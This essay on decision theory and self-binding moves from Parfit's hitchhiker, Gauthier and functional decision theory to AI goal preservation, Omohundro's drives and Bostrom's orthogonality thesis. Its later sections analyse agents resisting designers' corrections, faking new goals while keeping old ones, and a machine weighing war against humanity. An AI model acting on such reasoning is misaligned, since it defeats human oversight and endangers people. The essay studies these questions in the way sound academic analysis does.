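Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The only other driver for miles is a stranger. He promises her a great reward for driving him home, but he can't pay until they get there. He is *transparent*, meaning that he can't lie convincingly, and *never self-denying*, meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows that he would break his promise. The stranger can tell, so she refuses, and he spends the night in the desert.

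Deciding to pay would get him home, but according to Parfit, he can't decide to do something that he knows he won't do. If he can decide to pay, he must have stopped being someone who never acts against his own interests.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a harsher version in which the hitchhiker will die if she gets no lift. Death is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000, the driver wants $1,000, and the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy.

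1. A hitchhiker who would pay loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average.
2. One who promises to pay but wouldn't loses 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average.

People who follow causal decision theory are in the second group, because paying has no good effects once they reach the city. Those who follow evidential decision theory are too, because someone who already knows she is safe would learn nothing good from finding that she had paid.

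The driver wants only the money and doesn't care why the hitchhiker hands it over. The hitchhiker's goals therefore affect the outcome through her behaviour, and she can get a lift in several ways without changing her goals.

### Five ways to bind oneself

The oldest method is external restraint. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and tighten the ropes if he begs to be released. The social theorist Jon Elster made him the model of self-binding in his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*. The ropes stop Ulysses from going to the Sirens but not from wanting to, and they would also stop him from helping if the ship hit a rock.

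A penalty leaves the option open but makes it expensive. Schelling's house buyer, for example, used a bet to make paying a high price too costly for himself. Similarly, the hitchhiker could agree to forfeit $1,500 to a third party if she fails to pay the driver. Paying the driver would then save her $500. But once she is home, the third party could offer to settle for $900. She would save $100 by cheating the driver, and the third party would get $900 instead of nothing. The penalty works only if they can't renegotiate it.

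The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed *resolute choice*, in which an agent forms a plan and then carries it out because she chose it, even if she would now choose differently starting afresh. Resolute choice needs no ropes or third parties to hold her to the plan. The hitchhiker could instead adopt a new decision procedure, such as functional decision theory, or acquire new goals, such as a dislike of breaking promises strong enough to outweigh $1,000.

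| Method | Main cost | If others look only at behaviour | If others look at the goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| External restraint | Helpers or equipment, and no freedom to adapt | Works if they can see the restraint | Fails |
| Penalty | An enforcer who won't renegotiate, and the penalty itself if something forces a breach | Works if they know of it | Fails |
| Resolute choice | The loss from carrying out the plan | Works if they expect the agent to keep to it | Fails |
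| New decision procedure | Losses whenever it requires a sacrifice after a wrong prediction | Works if they can predict its results | Fails |
| New goals | Losses whenever the agent acts on them where nobody is responding to them | Works if they notice | Works if they notice |

Only the last method helps against the villain with the scanner. The others are alternatives when people care only about the agent's behaviour, and they have the advantage of letting the agent keep acting on its original goals in everything else. But an agent with unchanged goals may have no good reason to go through with the act.

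### Rational irrationality

Parfit discusses the *Self-interest Theory*, according to which it is rational for each person to do whatever will be best for himself. By this theory, the hitchhiker should make himself trustworthy if he can, since that would get him home. But when he then pays the stranger, he acts irrationally by the same theory, because he knows that paying is worse for him. Parfit accepts both verdicts and calls this *rational irrationality*.

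He defends the idea with a case he names after Schelling. A robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children one by one if he refuses. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. The robber will probably kill the whole family whatever the man does, because they could report his car. So the man swallows a drug that makes him temporarily insane. He tells the robber that he loves his children and asks him to kill them, and when the robber tortures him, he begs for more. Threats no longer work on him, and the robber's best option is to flee. Taking the drug was rational, but what the man does under its influence is plainly irrational.

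Parfit takes this to refute the general principle that if it is rational to acquire a motive and irrational to get rid of it, then it can't be irrational to act on it. It would be irrational for the man to sober up while the robber is in the house, but his behaviour is still irrational.

The case is weaker evidence about agents who adopt new goals. The drugged man still says that he loves his children, so the drug seems to have broken the connection between what he wants and what he does. An agent who has adopted goals V still chooses sensibly by the standard of V.

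Parfit also describes Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is for her books to be as good as possible. This desire makes her work rewarding, but also drives her to work until she collapses and becomes depressed. She could avoid the collapses only by caring much less about her books, but then her work would bore her, which would be worse. If a good life is a happy one, Kate acts irrationally when she overworks, though she can regard this as a consequence of having the best motives available to her. But if a good life consists in getting what one wants most, Parfit allows that her overwork may not be bad for her.

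Parfit also considers someone who changes his beliefs about rationality. Two people live on a desert island. One always carries out his threats, owns a bomb that could destroy the island, and uses it to enslave the other. The slave can free himself by visibly becoming someone who ignores threats. Suppose he can do this only by coming to believe that it is always rational to ignore them. He acquires the belief and is freed. One day the bomber forgets about the change and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. The other man refuses, and both die.

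Parfit argues that it was rational to acquire that belief, but that the refusal was irrational because it was disastrous for the man and did nobody any good. So a belief about rationality can be worth having and still be false. Parfit also gives a shorter argument. Suppose the Self-interest Theory implies that people should make themselves believe it is rational to keep costly promises. If the theory is true, the belief contradicts it and must be false. If the theory is false, its recommendation of the belief is not evidence for anything.

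### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier takes the opposite view. A *straightforward maximiser* always does what is best for herself. A *constrained maximiser* does the same, except that she cooperates with people she takes to be constrained maximisers too. As Darwall (2022) explains, Gauthier starts from the fact that people often can't make beneficial agreements unless they are disposed to keep them. Gauthier concludes that constrained maximisation is the correct theory of rational conduct, and not merely a beneficial one to believe. Parfit's island example is meant to block this kind of inference.

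Gauthier assumes that people are *translucent* rather than transparent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not perfectly. Whether constraint benefits an agent depends on how accurate those judgements are. In the one-off prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose that a share r of people are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. When one meets a straightforward maximiser, she mistakes him for a constrained one with probability q, and then she cooperates and gets 0.

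1. A constrained maximiser averages 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q.
2. A straightforward maximiser averages 1 + 4rq.
3. Constraint therefore pays only if p/q is above 3/2 + 1/(2r).

p must be more than twice q if nearly everyone is constrained, more than 2.5 times q if half are, and more than 6.5 times q if only a tenth are. The experiments on predicting strangers' choices suggest that people fall well short of these ratios. At the accuracy found there, people who trust 80% of cooperators also trust about 65% of defectors. If both members of a pair have to trust each other and they judge independently, p is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and q is 0.65, so the ratio is only about 1. Constraint may still be worthwhile among people who know each other well, or where cheating brings a smaller gain.

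Even when becoming a constrained maximiser benefits an agent, we can ask whether she acts rationally when she cooperates. MacIntosh (1989) points out in *Two Gauthiers?* that Gauthier himself defines a rational choice as the one that best satisfies the agent's present preferences. If the constrained maximiser still has the preferences she started with, she would satisfy them better by defecting. Gauthier replies that we should judge dispositions by their results, and that an act is rational if it comes from the best disposition.

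MacIntosh objects that the best disposition changes over time. Suppose an agent's partner moves first and cooperates because he can see that she is constrained. From then on, the straightforward disposition is the most useful one for her. If she adopts it and acts on it, she defects, and this is also rational by Gauthier's rule. Gauthier can avoid this result by making the constrained disposition permanent, but permanence only explains why she cooperates, without giving her a reason to do so.

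MacIntosh suggests that a constrained maximiser might have something like a reflex or a hypnotic compulsion that overrides her preferences. Installing such a mechanism could be rational, but the actions it caused would be neither rational nor fully voluntary. Alternatively, she might have changed her preferences, so that she now wants, on balance, to cooperate with people who share this preference. She then has no wish to defect and no reason to change back. MacIntosh prefers this second reading, though it means that the agent is no longer constrained. She is a straightforward maximiser with new goals, much like the agents with conditional goals V in the one-off prisoner's dilemma.

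MacIntosh makes the same complaint about McClennen's resolute agents. He asks why a prisoner who still wants the shortest possible sentence should keep to her resolution when breaking it would shorten her sentence. A defender of resolute choice can reply that she foresaw this moment when she made the plan, and that nothing since has shown the plan to be a mistake, so she has no new reason to abandon it. MacIntosh assumes that only her present preferences among the remaining options count, which McClennen denies, and neither can prove his view without assuming it.

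For an agent that has really changed its goals, the dispute is easier to settle. Paying the driver is the best choice by V and a loss by U. It is rational if we judge choices by the goals an agent has when it makes them, as MacIntosh does. It is irrational if we judge them by the agent's original goals, or by its interests, as Parfit does. MacIntosh and Parfit could agree about everything that happens in the desert and in the city and still disagree about whether paying is rational. The agent already counted the loss when it decided whether to change its goals, because the value it used, U(a(V), r(V)), includes it.

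### Paying the driver with unchanged goals

Functional decision theorists hold that the hitchhiker can have a good reason to pay even if she cares only about money and survival. On reaching the city, she asks which output of her decision procedure would have the best results. If the output were "don't pay", the driver would probably have foreseen it and left her to die. So she pays, even though she is already safe and the driver can't take her back.

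Yudkowsky and Soares argue that causal and evidential theorists would choose to bind themselves in advance to pay. But binding takes foresight and sometimes money, and someone who reliably does what she would have bound herself to do doesn't need to bind herself. They add that an evidential theorist facing Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, because she would take both boxes if she saw a full one, and the predictor foresees this. A functional decision theorist never has to pay to avoid information in this way.

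Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that the hitchhiker's problem has exactly the same structure as the transparent boxes. In each, someone provides a benefit worth $1,000,000 if she predicts that the agent will give up $1,000 after getting it. Yet many philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is because the desert is more vivid, or because cheating someone who saved your life seems like a betrayal. If the reason is betrayal, these philosophers are acting on a goal other than money. Their willingness to pay the driver then doesn't support functional decision theory, since a causal theorist who hates betrayal would pay too.

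### Schwarz's criticism

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the paper on functional decision theory for a journal, explains in his blog post *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) why he finds the theory unconvincing. Suppose a man has done something that would ruin him if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but sometimes wrong. A functional decision theorist refuses to pay, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is insane, because the man is already being blackmailed and nothing he does now can change that.

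The example requires a much more accurate predictor than most such examples do. Suppose that ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and that the blackmailer approaches everyone who would pay. If she mistakenly approaches a refuser with probability e, refusing costs $1,000,000 × e on average, while paying costs $1. Refusing is cheaper only if e is below one in a million. If she is right 99% of the time, refusing would cost $10,000 on average, so a functional decision theorist would pay.

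With a predictor this good, hardly any refuser ends up in the man's position, but Schwarz's objection still applies because the rare one who does loses $1,000,000 to save $1. Schwarz admits that selfish people in a world like ours might do better over a lifetime by following functional decision theory. He thinks a fairer test is to put followers of each theory in the same situations, however those situations came about, and by that test causal theorists generally do better. Yudkowsky and Soares would also count how often each kind of agent gets into each situation, so the two sides can disagree about which agent does better even when they agree on every payoff.

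In another case from Schwarz, the difficulty doesn't come from a rare mistake. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist in misery than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, he would probably never have been born. He therefore has children, and his life is much worse than a causal decision theorist's would be in his place. His own choice can't affect whether he was born, because that depended on his father's earlier choice.

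Schwarz also questions whether the theory is well defined. A decision procedure is a mathematical function, so supposing that it gives a different output is like supposing that 2 + 2 = 5. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false supposition, including both that box B is full and that it is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this their theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. But they note that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproven claims that may turn out to be impossible.

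### Different motives instead of a different theory

Schwarz grants that an agent known to refuse blackmail has an advantage, but he would give it this advantage by changing its utility function rather than its decision theory. If a man is so proud that he would rather be ruined than submit to his blackmailer, refusing is his best choice by ordinary causal reasoning. A prisoner who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own likewise has a reason to stay silent. To design a successful agent for our world, Schwarz would build a causal decision theorist who cares what happens to others.

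In his version of the twins' dilemma, both prisoners get 5 years if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10 years. A prisoner who weights both sentences equally compares the totals. If her twin stays silent, the total is 2 years if she stays silent and 10 if she confesses. If her twin confesses, the total is 10 either way. Silence is therefore never worse, but if she gave her twin's sentence even slightly less weight than her own, she would confess if she expected her twin to confess. With any weight above 1/9, she would still stay silent if she expected her twin to stay silent. So moderate concern for each other would keep both prisoners silent only if they trusted each other to stay silent.

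If the blackmailer approaches the proud man by mistake, he refuses and is ruined, just as the functional decision theorist is, and he loses just as much by his original goals. But he gets something he now wants more, which is not to have submitted. Schwarz's proposal therefore makes the refusal easier to justify at the moment of choice, but it doesn't reduce the loss as measured by U. Schwarz's charge of insanity rests on judging the man by goals that don't include pride.

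The two designs behave differently elsewhere. Schwarz's agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which doesn't worry him because he thinks such situations practically never arise. Its pride may also lead it into quarrels when nobody was trying to predict it. The functional decision theorist has no such pride, and it can deal with predictors that its designer never thought of. But people can recognise pride or kindness without understanding decision theory, so changing an agent's motives may deter or reassure them more effectively than changing its decision theory.

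### The toxin puzzle

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka described an offer that rewards an intention rather than an act or a goal. A billionaire will pay you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A machine will check at midnight whether you have this intention, and if you do, the money will be in your account by morning. You keep it whether or not you then drink the toxin. Kavka rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist or arranging a penalty for not drinking.

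By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. At midnight you can foresee that you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to, so it is hard to see how you could intend to drink. Parfit's remark that the hitchhiker can't decide to do what he knows he won't do applies here too.

The replacement test shows that the prize doesn't depend directly on goals. Someone who likes the taste of the toxin and someone who hates it but always carries out her plans can both intend to drink it, and both get the money. The prize doesn't depend on the act either, since a person who sincerely intends to drink and then changes her mind at noon keeps the $1,000,000. Her intention was sincere, like that of the rabbi who meant to buy petrol when he turned into the petrol station.

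For someone who predicts herself accurately, however, the puzzle is much like the hitchhiker's problem. She can intend to drink only if she will drink, so to get the money she must also accept a day's illness. A resolute chooser can do this, and presumably a functional decision theorist can too. Someone else could acquire a strong dislike of abandoning her intentions, which would still give her a reason to drink the next afternoon, provided she could acquire the dislike before midnight without breaking Kavka's rules.

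A person who wrongly predicts her own behaviour does best, because she sincerely expects to drink, passes the test, and then doesn't drink. The same mistake would help her as the hitchhiker in Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the desert case, where the driver detects lies, because a promise she sincerely expects to keep is not a lie. They rule this out by assuming that their agents are smart enough to know what they will do in the city. A driver who could predict behaviour directly would leave her in the desert.

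### What happens after the change?

If the hitchhiker acquires an aversion only to breaking this one promise, it will stop affecting her choices once she has paid. But a general aversion to breaking promises would continue to affect them, and might lead her to change her goals further in ways she would not originally have wanted.

This is what happened to Miller and colleagues' paperclip maximiser, which merged its goals with a thumbtack maximiser's and later gave in to an agent that hated paperclips. To put numbers on the story, suppose that the merger raised the output of each item from 1 million to 3 million, and that war with the newcomer would have cut each back to 1 million. Surrender meant no paperclips and 10 million thumbtacks, which was far better by the merged goals:

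| | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Value by merged goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the merger | 1 million | 1 million | 2 million |
| After the merger | 3 million | 3 million | 6 million |
| War with the newcomer | 1 million | 1 million | 2 million |
| Surrender to the newcomer | 0 | 10 million | 10 million |

Miller and colleagues suggest that whenever an agent changes its goals, it should also acquire a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by *any* of its past goals. The remedy works in this example. Surrender would mean no paperclips instead of 1 million, so the agent refuses and fights.

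The word "any" matters because an agent that checked later changes only against its original goals would be useless as a partner in the promise game. Once its partner had trusted it, removing its guilt would raise its payoff by those goals from 5 to 8, so the change would pass. If the agent must also satisfy the goals it adopted, which include a dislike of broken promises, the change fails. This protects people who relied on the adopted goals, such as the partner, while the check against the original goals protects the agent from its later selves.

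But the remedy doesn't protect the agent against a worse threat. Suppose that war would leave no paperclips at all, while surrender would leave 1,000 of them where nobody could reach them. Surrender is then better by both the original goals and the merged ones, so the rule allows it, and the agent again ends up hating paperclips. Because the rule compares each change with refusing it, someone who can make refusal bad enough by all of the agent's past goals can still change the agent's goals however he likes. To prevent this, the agent would also need to be known for not giving in to threats.

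The rule can also preserve goals that are no longer useful. Miller and colleagues' other paperclip maximiser learned to hate green paperclips so that its enemies would make them. Once the enemies have left, dropping the hatred would better serve its original goals, because otherwise it will destroy green paperclips. But the rule forbids the change, because more green paperclips would then survive, which is worse by the goals it adopted.

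The agent could have avoided this by choosing its new goals more carefully. For example, it could have come to hate the existence of green paperclips only until a certain date, after which it would stop minding them without having to change its goals again. But the date would have to fall after the enemies had made the paperclips and left, and the agent may not know when that will be.

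## Do rational agents have reason to keep their goals unchanged?

Most of the agents described so far had something to gain by changing their goals, but writers on artificial intelligence have usually expected almost any rational agent to try to keep its goals. Omohundro (2008) made an early and influential case for this in *The Basic AI Drives*, and philosophers and computer scientists have since refined it.

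### The argument for goal preservation

Omohundro's usual example is a robot that wants only to win as many chess games as possible against good players. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) considers what happens if someone tries to make the robot care about checkers too. Suppose it now wins 100 games of chess a month and would win 50 games of each after the change. The robot judges the change by its present goal, which gives checkers no value, so it counts a drop from 100 wins to 50 and resists.

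The general argument has four steps:

1. An agent judges a proposed change by its present goals, U.
2. If it adopts goals V, it will later choose whatever is best by V.
3. Those choices will usually do less for U than the choices it would have made with goals U.
4. So it usually has a reason to keep U.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls this *goal-content integrity* and limits it to *final goals*, the things an agent wants for their own sake. The robot will drop a favourite opening when it finds a better one, because it wanted the opening only as a means of winning. Bostrom thinks that keeping final goals is in a sense more basic than staying alive, at least for software. A program that can copy itself loses little if someone deletes one copy and another carries on with the same goals, but it may lose everything it cares about if it survives with different goals.

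Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an urge. Nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, he says, though most people have good reason to do so. The argument likewise gives the agent a reason to keep its goals, but other reasons can outweigh it.

### The exceptions

Omohundro himself gives three cases in which an agent may have reason to change its goals, all of which arise because the agent has to store its utility function physically. It may have goals about its own goals, such as wanting its stored utility function to have the value zero. It may want to save the space that the function takes up. Or it may want to influence others, for example by having a taste for revenge that deters attackers, an idea Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman.

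An agent can have reason to delete part of its utility function if that part takes up a lot of memory and will probably never be needed. Suppose a paperclip maximiser's utility function has a long clause about how to count paperclips made of antimatter. Deleting the clause would free enough memory to make 10 more paperclips. There is a one in a million chance that the clause will ever matter, and if it did, not having it would be as bad as losing 1 million paperclips. The expected loss from deleting it is 1 paperclip and the gain is 10, so the agent deletes it. The change is worthwhile even if nobody else notices it, because it gives the agent more options. The two-line proof assumes that changing the utility function doesn't do this.

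Bostrom's list also includes the resources needed to store goals, and goals about goals. He divides influence on others into two kinds. In *social signalling*, others use an agent's goals to predict what it will do, as the partner in the promise game does. An agent might therefore make honouring its commitments a final goal and let others check that it has this goal. With *social preferences*, others care which goals the agent has. The villain with the scanner is an extreme example. Bostrom adds that an agent might change its goals either to satisfy or to frustrate such preferences. His distinction is close to the one between dependence through behaviour and direct dependence.

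In a footnote, he mentions an agent that follows evidential decision theory and believes that similar agents exist elsewhere in the universe. If it adopts goals that are kind to them, this is evidence that they have adopted goals that are kind to it. But he points out that it could get an equivalent result by keeping its goals and acting, at each moment, as if it had the kinder ones.

Omohundro's own examples of agents accepting new goals under pressure are fairly ordinary, although he calls the exceptions "rare and artificial". A very poor system might take a marketer's money in return for promoting his products. A defeated army of machines might accept changes that preserve some of its goals to avoid destruction. A criminal system might agree to value obeying the law to stay out of prison. Even the chess robot would accept the checkers if it would otherwise be unplugged, because 50 wins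 a month are better than none.

Omohundro may mean only that agents seldom want to change their goals when nobody is pressing them to. That is plausible for an agent whose goals others can't see or don't care about, but an agent that often needs the trust or tolerance of others may face such pressure every day. People also let their goals drift, as Bostrom notes, and sometimes change them knowingly. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake once it is born.

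### Which agents keep their goals?

Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). At each step, their agent chooses an act in the world and the utility function it will use for its next choice. The environment then responds with a *percept*, which is whatever the agent observes. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less.

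Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, typing a certain command replaces the agent's utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent wants to do this depends on how it values the future, and they distinguish three kinds of agent. A *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the goals it will have by then. An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present goals, but assumes that it will keep choosing as it does now even if it modifies itself. A *realistic* agent also judges by its present goals, but accounts for how new goals would change its later choices.

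Suppose that the agent averages 0.5 per step while it is trying to win and 0.05 once it no longer cares about winning, and that each step counts 90% as much as the one before. If it keeps its goals, it can expect 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + … = 5.

| Kind of agent | Value it expects from keeping its goals | Value it expects from typing the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
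| Realistic | 5 | 0.95 |

The hedonistic agent expects to score 1 at every step, so it types the command. The ignorant agent sees no difference and may type it by accident. The realistic agent would still get 0.5 from its present move if it typed the command, but it foresees that its later moves would be careless. It therefore expects 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95 from typing it, and does not change its goals.

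Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally makes only harmless changes to itself. Hibbard had already proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which assumes that the agent changes itself only if it strictly gains by doing so. The later proof holds however the agent breaks ties.

The hedonistic agent seems to abandon nothing it valued when it stops trying to win at chess, because it never cared about chess as such. It is therefore probably not a further exception to goal preservation. Miller and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a machine discovers that it can turn up the internal meter that measures its progress. They think the designers were wrong about the machine's goal, and that it wanted a high reading all along and made progress only to get one.

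Goal preservation can be a problem for an agent's designers. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the agent to learn better goals over time, it may want to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes *modification independence*, which has two parts. First, the utility functions must rank only acts and percepts, so that changes the agent makes to itself have no value of their own. Second, the probability of each percept may depend on what the agent has done in the world, but not on how it has changed itself. The researchers describe this as "mainly a technical assumption" and think it reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity.

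The assumption lets them replace any plan that includes changes of goals with a plan that doesn't:

1. Take a plan in which the agent changes its goals along the way.
2. Write down what it does in the world at each step, given what it has seen.
3. Now consider an agent that does exactly the same things and never changes its goals.
4. Since percepts depend only on deeds, both agents see the same things with the same probabilities.
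5. Both plans therefore have the same value by the original goals, so changing goals can't beat the best plan without a change.

This argument extends the two-line proof over many steps and fails at the same point. Step 3 describes an agent that keeps goals U but behaves as V-agents do. The villain with the scanner shoots that agent and spares V-agents, so step 4 is false. A realistic agent facing him changes its goals because it foresees the consequences and judges them by its present goals. Those two features were supposed to make it keep its goals.

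The assumption also excludes milder cases. In the promise game, the partner decides whether to trust the agent before the agent has kept or broken any promise. If the partner responds to the agent's guilt, what the agent observes next depends on a change it made to itself. But the theorem applies to the villain who inspects the workshop in the evening, because he responds only to the thumbtacks he finds there.

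The model rules out all of Omohundro's exceptions, because both parts of the assumption hold and changing goals uses no resources. Goals about goals would make utility depend on the change, storage requirements would make some utility functions take more resources to keep than others, and influence on others would make percepts depend on the change. So the theorem shows that a realistic agent has no reason to change its goals when none of these exceptions applies, but not that the exceptions are rare.

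Part of the result holds without the assumption, since a realistic agent still does as well as it can by its original goals, though this is nearly true by definition, as Everitt and colleagues say. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber reached a similarly modest conclusion about the *Gödel machine*, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. As Hibbard quotes him, the machine can rewrite its utility function only if it first proves that this is useful by its *present* utility function. Hibbard takes this to agree with his own result, but it allows for cases like the scanner, where a Gödel machine that could prove what the villain would do would adopt V.

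In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) drop the assumption that the agent is separate from its environment, and study environments that can read and modify the agent's program. An agent in such an environment has to consider whether the environment might change its goals, as well as whether to change them itself.

The theorem also assumes that the agent chooses perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that the option to self-modify is no longer harmless when an agent's rationality is limited. A bad change to an agent's goals could be a serious mistake, because the agent would then make every later choice in pursuit of something slightly different. For this reason, Omohundro expects self-improving machines to study themselves carefully before changing anything.

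### Can any level of intelligence go with any goal?

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent machine could therefore have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach.

The thesis resembles David Hume's view that reason alone doesn't tell us what to want, but it is narrower. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* makes the comparison and suggests that even "intelligence" has too many connotations, and that "efficiency" might be a better word. Bostrom illustrates the difference between intelligence and rationality with Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild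 headache next Wednesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be extremely good at planning his life around it.

Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple mind may have no room for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The second exception concerns whether a combination can last, and Miller and colleagues build on this idea. They distinguish two versions of the thesis:

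- By the *strong* version, almost any pair of intelligence and goal is compatible in *every* environment.
- By the *weak* version, almost any such pair is compatible in *some* environment.

They accept the weak version but reject the strong one, because high intelligence and a pure love of paperclips don't last together in the villain's workshop. An agent that loves only paperclips and is clever enough to understand the scanner will stop loving only paperclips. A less intelligent agent may keep its goals, but the villain will soon shoot it.

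This is a fair objection to the strong version, but Bostrom probably never held that version. He claims that the combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and in the same paper he describes agents that change their goals to impress others. The clever agent also combines its intelligence with its original goal until it changes that goal, so the counterexample works only if "compatible" means "able to last".

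Miller and colleagues recognise that they could have presented their examples as exceptions to goal preservation. They prefer to target orthogonality because whether an agent changes its goals depends on how intelligent it is. That is true, but more intelligence may help an agent either see the advantage of new goals or fake them and keep the old ones.

### One dominant agent

Miller and colleagues consider three environments. In the first, one artificial agent is by far the most powerful and doesn't have to care how anyone treats it. It gains nothing by impressing others, so the argument for goal preservation applies fully.

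But the agent may have needed others while it was gaining power. In Miller and colleagues' story, the paperclip maximiser begins as a modest program that its programmers can switch off. To reassure them, it gives half the weight in its goals to paperclips and half to what the programmers want. It then realises that everyone else has reason to fear it, so it gives a third each to paperclips, the programmers and the rest of humanity. As a result, it no longer wants to turn people into paperclips by the time it is strong enough to do so.

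From then on, the agent has reason to preserve the goals it adopted. Going back to paperclips alone would be a disaster by the standard of its mixed goals, and nobody can force it to anymore. A dominant agent therefore tends to keep whatever goals it has when it becomes dominant, which may not be the ones it started with. An agent that can become dominant quickly, before it needs anyone's trust, is the most likely to keep its original goals.

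### A few powerful agents

In the second environment, a few other agents are strong enough to matter. Miller and colleagues expect an agent there to make some changes to its goals. Most of the promises, threats and bargains discussed earlier belong to this environment.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that a machine that might be able to defeat humanity but can't be confident of it is less dangerous, because it is less likely to win a conflict and has less motive to start one. The most important factor is how the value it expects from cooperating compares with the value it expects from fighting.

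For example, suppose winning a war would be worth 100 to a machine by its original goals, losing 0, and cooperation 30. If the machine is sure to win, it will attack. If it has only a 20% chance, attacking has an expected value of 20, so it would rather cooperate. But people may refuse to cooperate with a machine that would attack them as soon as its chances improved. If new goals would gain their trust, the machine should be willing to adopt them even if they lowered the value of cooperation, by its original goals, by as much as 10. As its chance of winning rises, it should accept less of a loss, and at 30% it should accept none.

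### Fierce competition

Miller and colleagues make their boldest claim about the third environment. They call it *hyper-competitive* and define it by four conditions:

1. Many artificial agents compete for limited resources that they need to survive.
2. An agent that is slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies.
3. All the agents have the same technology.
4. They don't coordinate to reduce the competition.

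In one example, agents meet in random pairs every day and play a game like the prisoner's dilemma. They can reliably agree to cooperate only if each agent's goals show that it will cooperate on condition that the other's goals show the same. Each agent gives a fraction *p* of the weight in its goals to influencing others in such ways and 1 − *p* to everything else it wants, such as paperclips. Agents with a higher *p* get more resources.

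Suppose all the agents have the same *p*, below 1. One of them raises its *p* a little and gets slightly more resources than its neighbours. Falling slightly behind is fatal, so the others must match it. Someone can then raise *p* again, and the process continues until almost nothing of the original goals is left. Miller and colleagues compare this to a market in which firms compete until none of them makes a profit.

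They also use an example from one author's economics lectures. A starving city asks Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels, for help. He destroys the remaining food and announces that he will free 70% of the people from the need to eat, choosing those who mutilate themselves most. If the survivors expected lives much better than death, some of those about to starve would have mutilated themselves more to take their places. So nearly everyone either accepts death or mutilates themselves until life is barely better than death. If the citizens could agree to limit the mutilation, the same number would survive with much less suffering.

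The agents might make a similar agreement to keep *p* low. They can partly observe one another's goals, which makes cheating harder. But an agent that had promised to keep half its weight on paperclips might try to win one neighbour's favour by breaking the promise in a way that only that neighbour could see.

### Does the weight really go to zero?

The first difficulty is that the meaning of *p* depends on the units we choose for guilt. In the promise game, an agent keeps its word only if its guilt outweighs a gain of 3. Suppose it gives its own payoff weight 1 − *p* and loses *p* for each broken promise. It then keeps its word if *p* is above 75%. If we instead count each broken promise as 100 small offences, it keeps its word if *p* is above about 3%. Only our description of the agent's goals has changed, so "the weight approaches one" is a claim about behaviour only if we also fix the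 units.

If we instead measure how much of its original goals an agent would sacrifice to avoid betraying others, the example depends on the assumption that more willingness to sacrifice always brings more resources. Miller and colleagues support this by comparing two possible allies, one who puts 50% of the weight in his goals on not betraying friends and one who puts 51%. Other things equal, people would choose the second. This is convincing when everyone competes to be the single most trustworthy partner. But in the promise game, any guilt above 3 earned the same trust, and guilt of 1,000 left the agent worse off than no guilt. If resources are highest at some moderate level of guilt, competition will push agents only to that level.

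Competition could also wear away the original goals because an agent that spends resources on paperclips has less to spend on staying ahead. Suppose two agents grow at the same rate, except that one uses 1% of its wealth each year to make paperclips. After 100 years it has about 37% as much wealth as its rival, and after 500 years less than 1%. If falling slightly behind is fatal, the agent making paperclips will die long before then.

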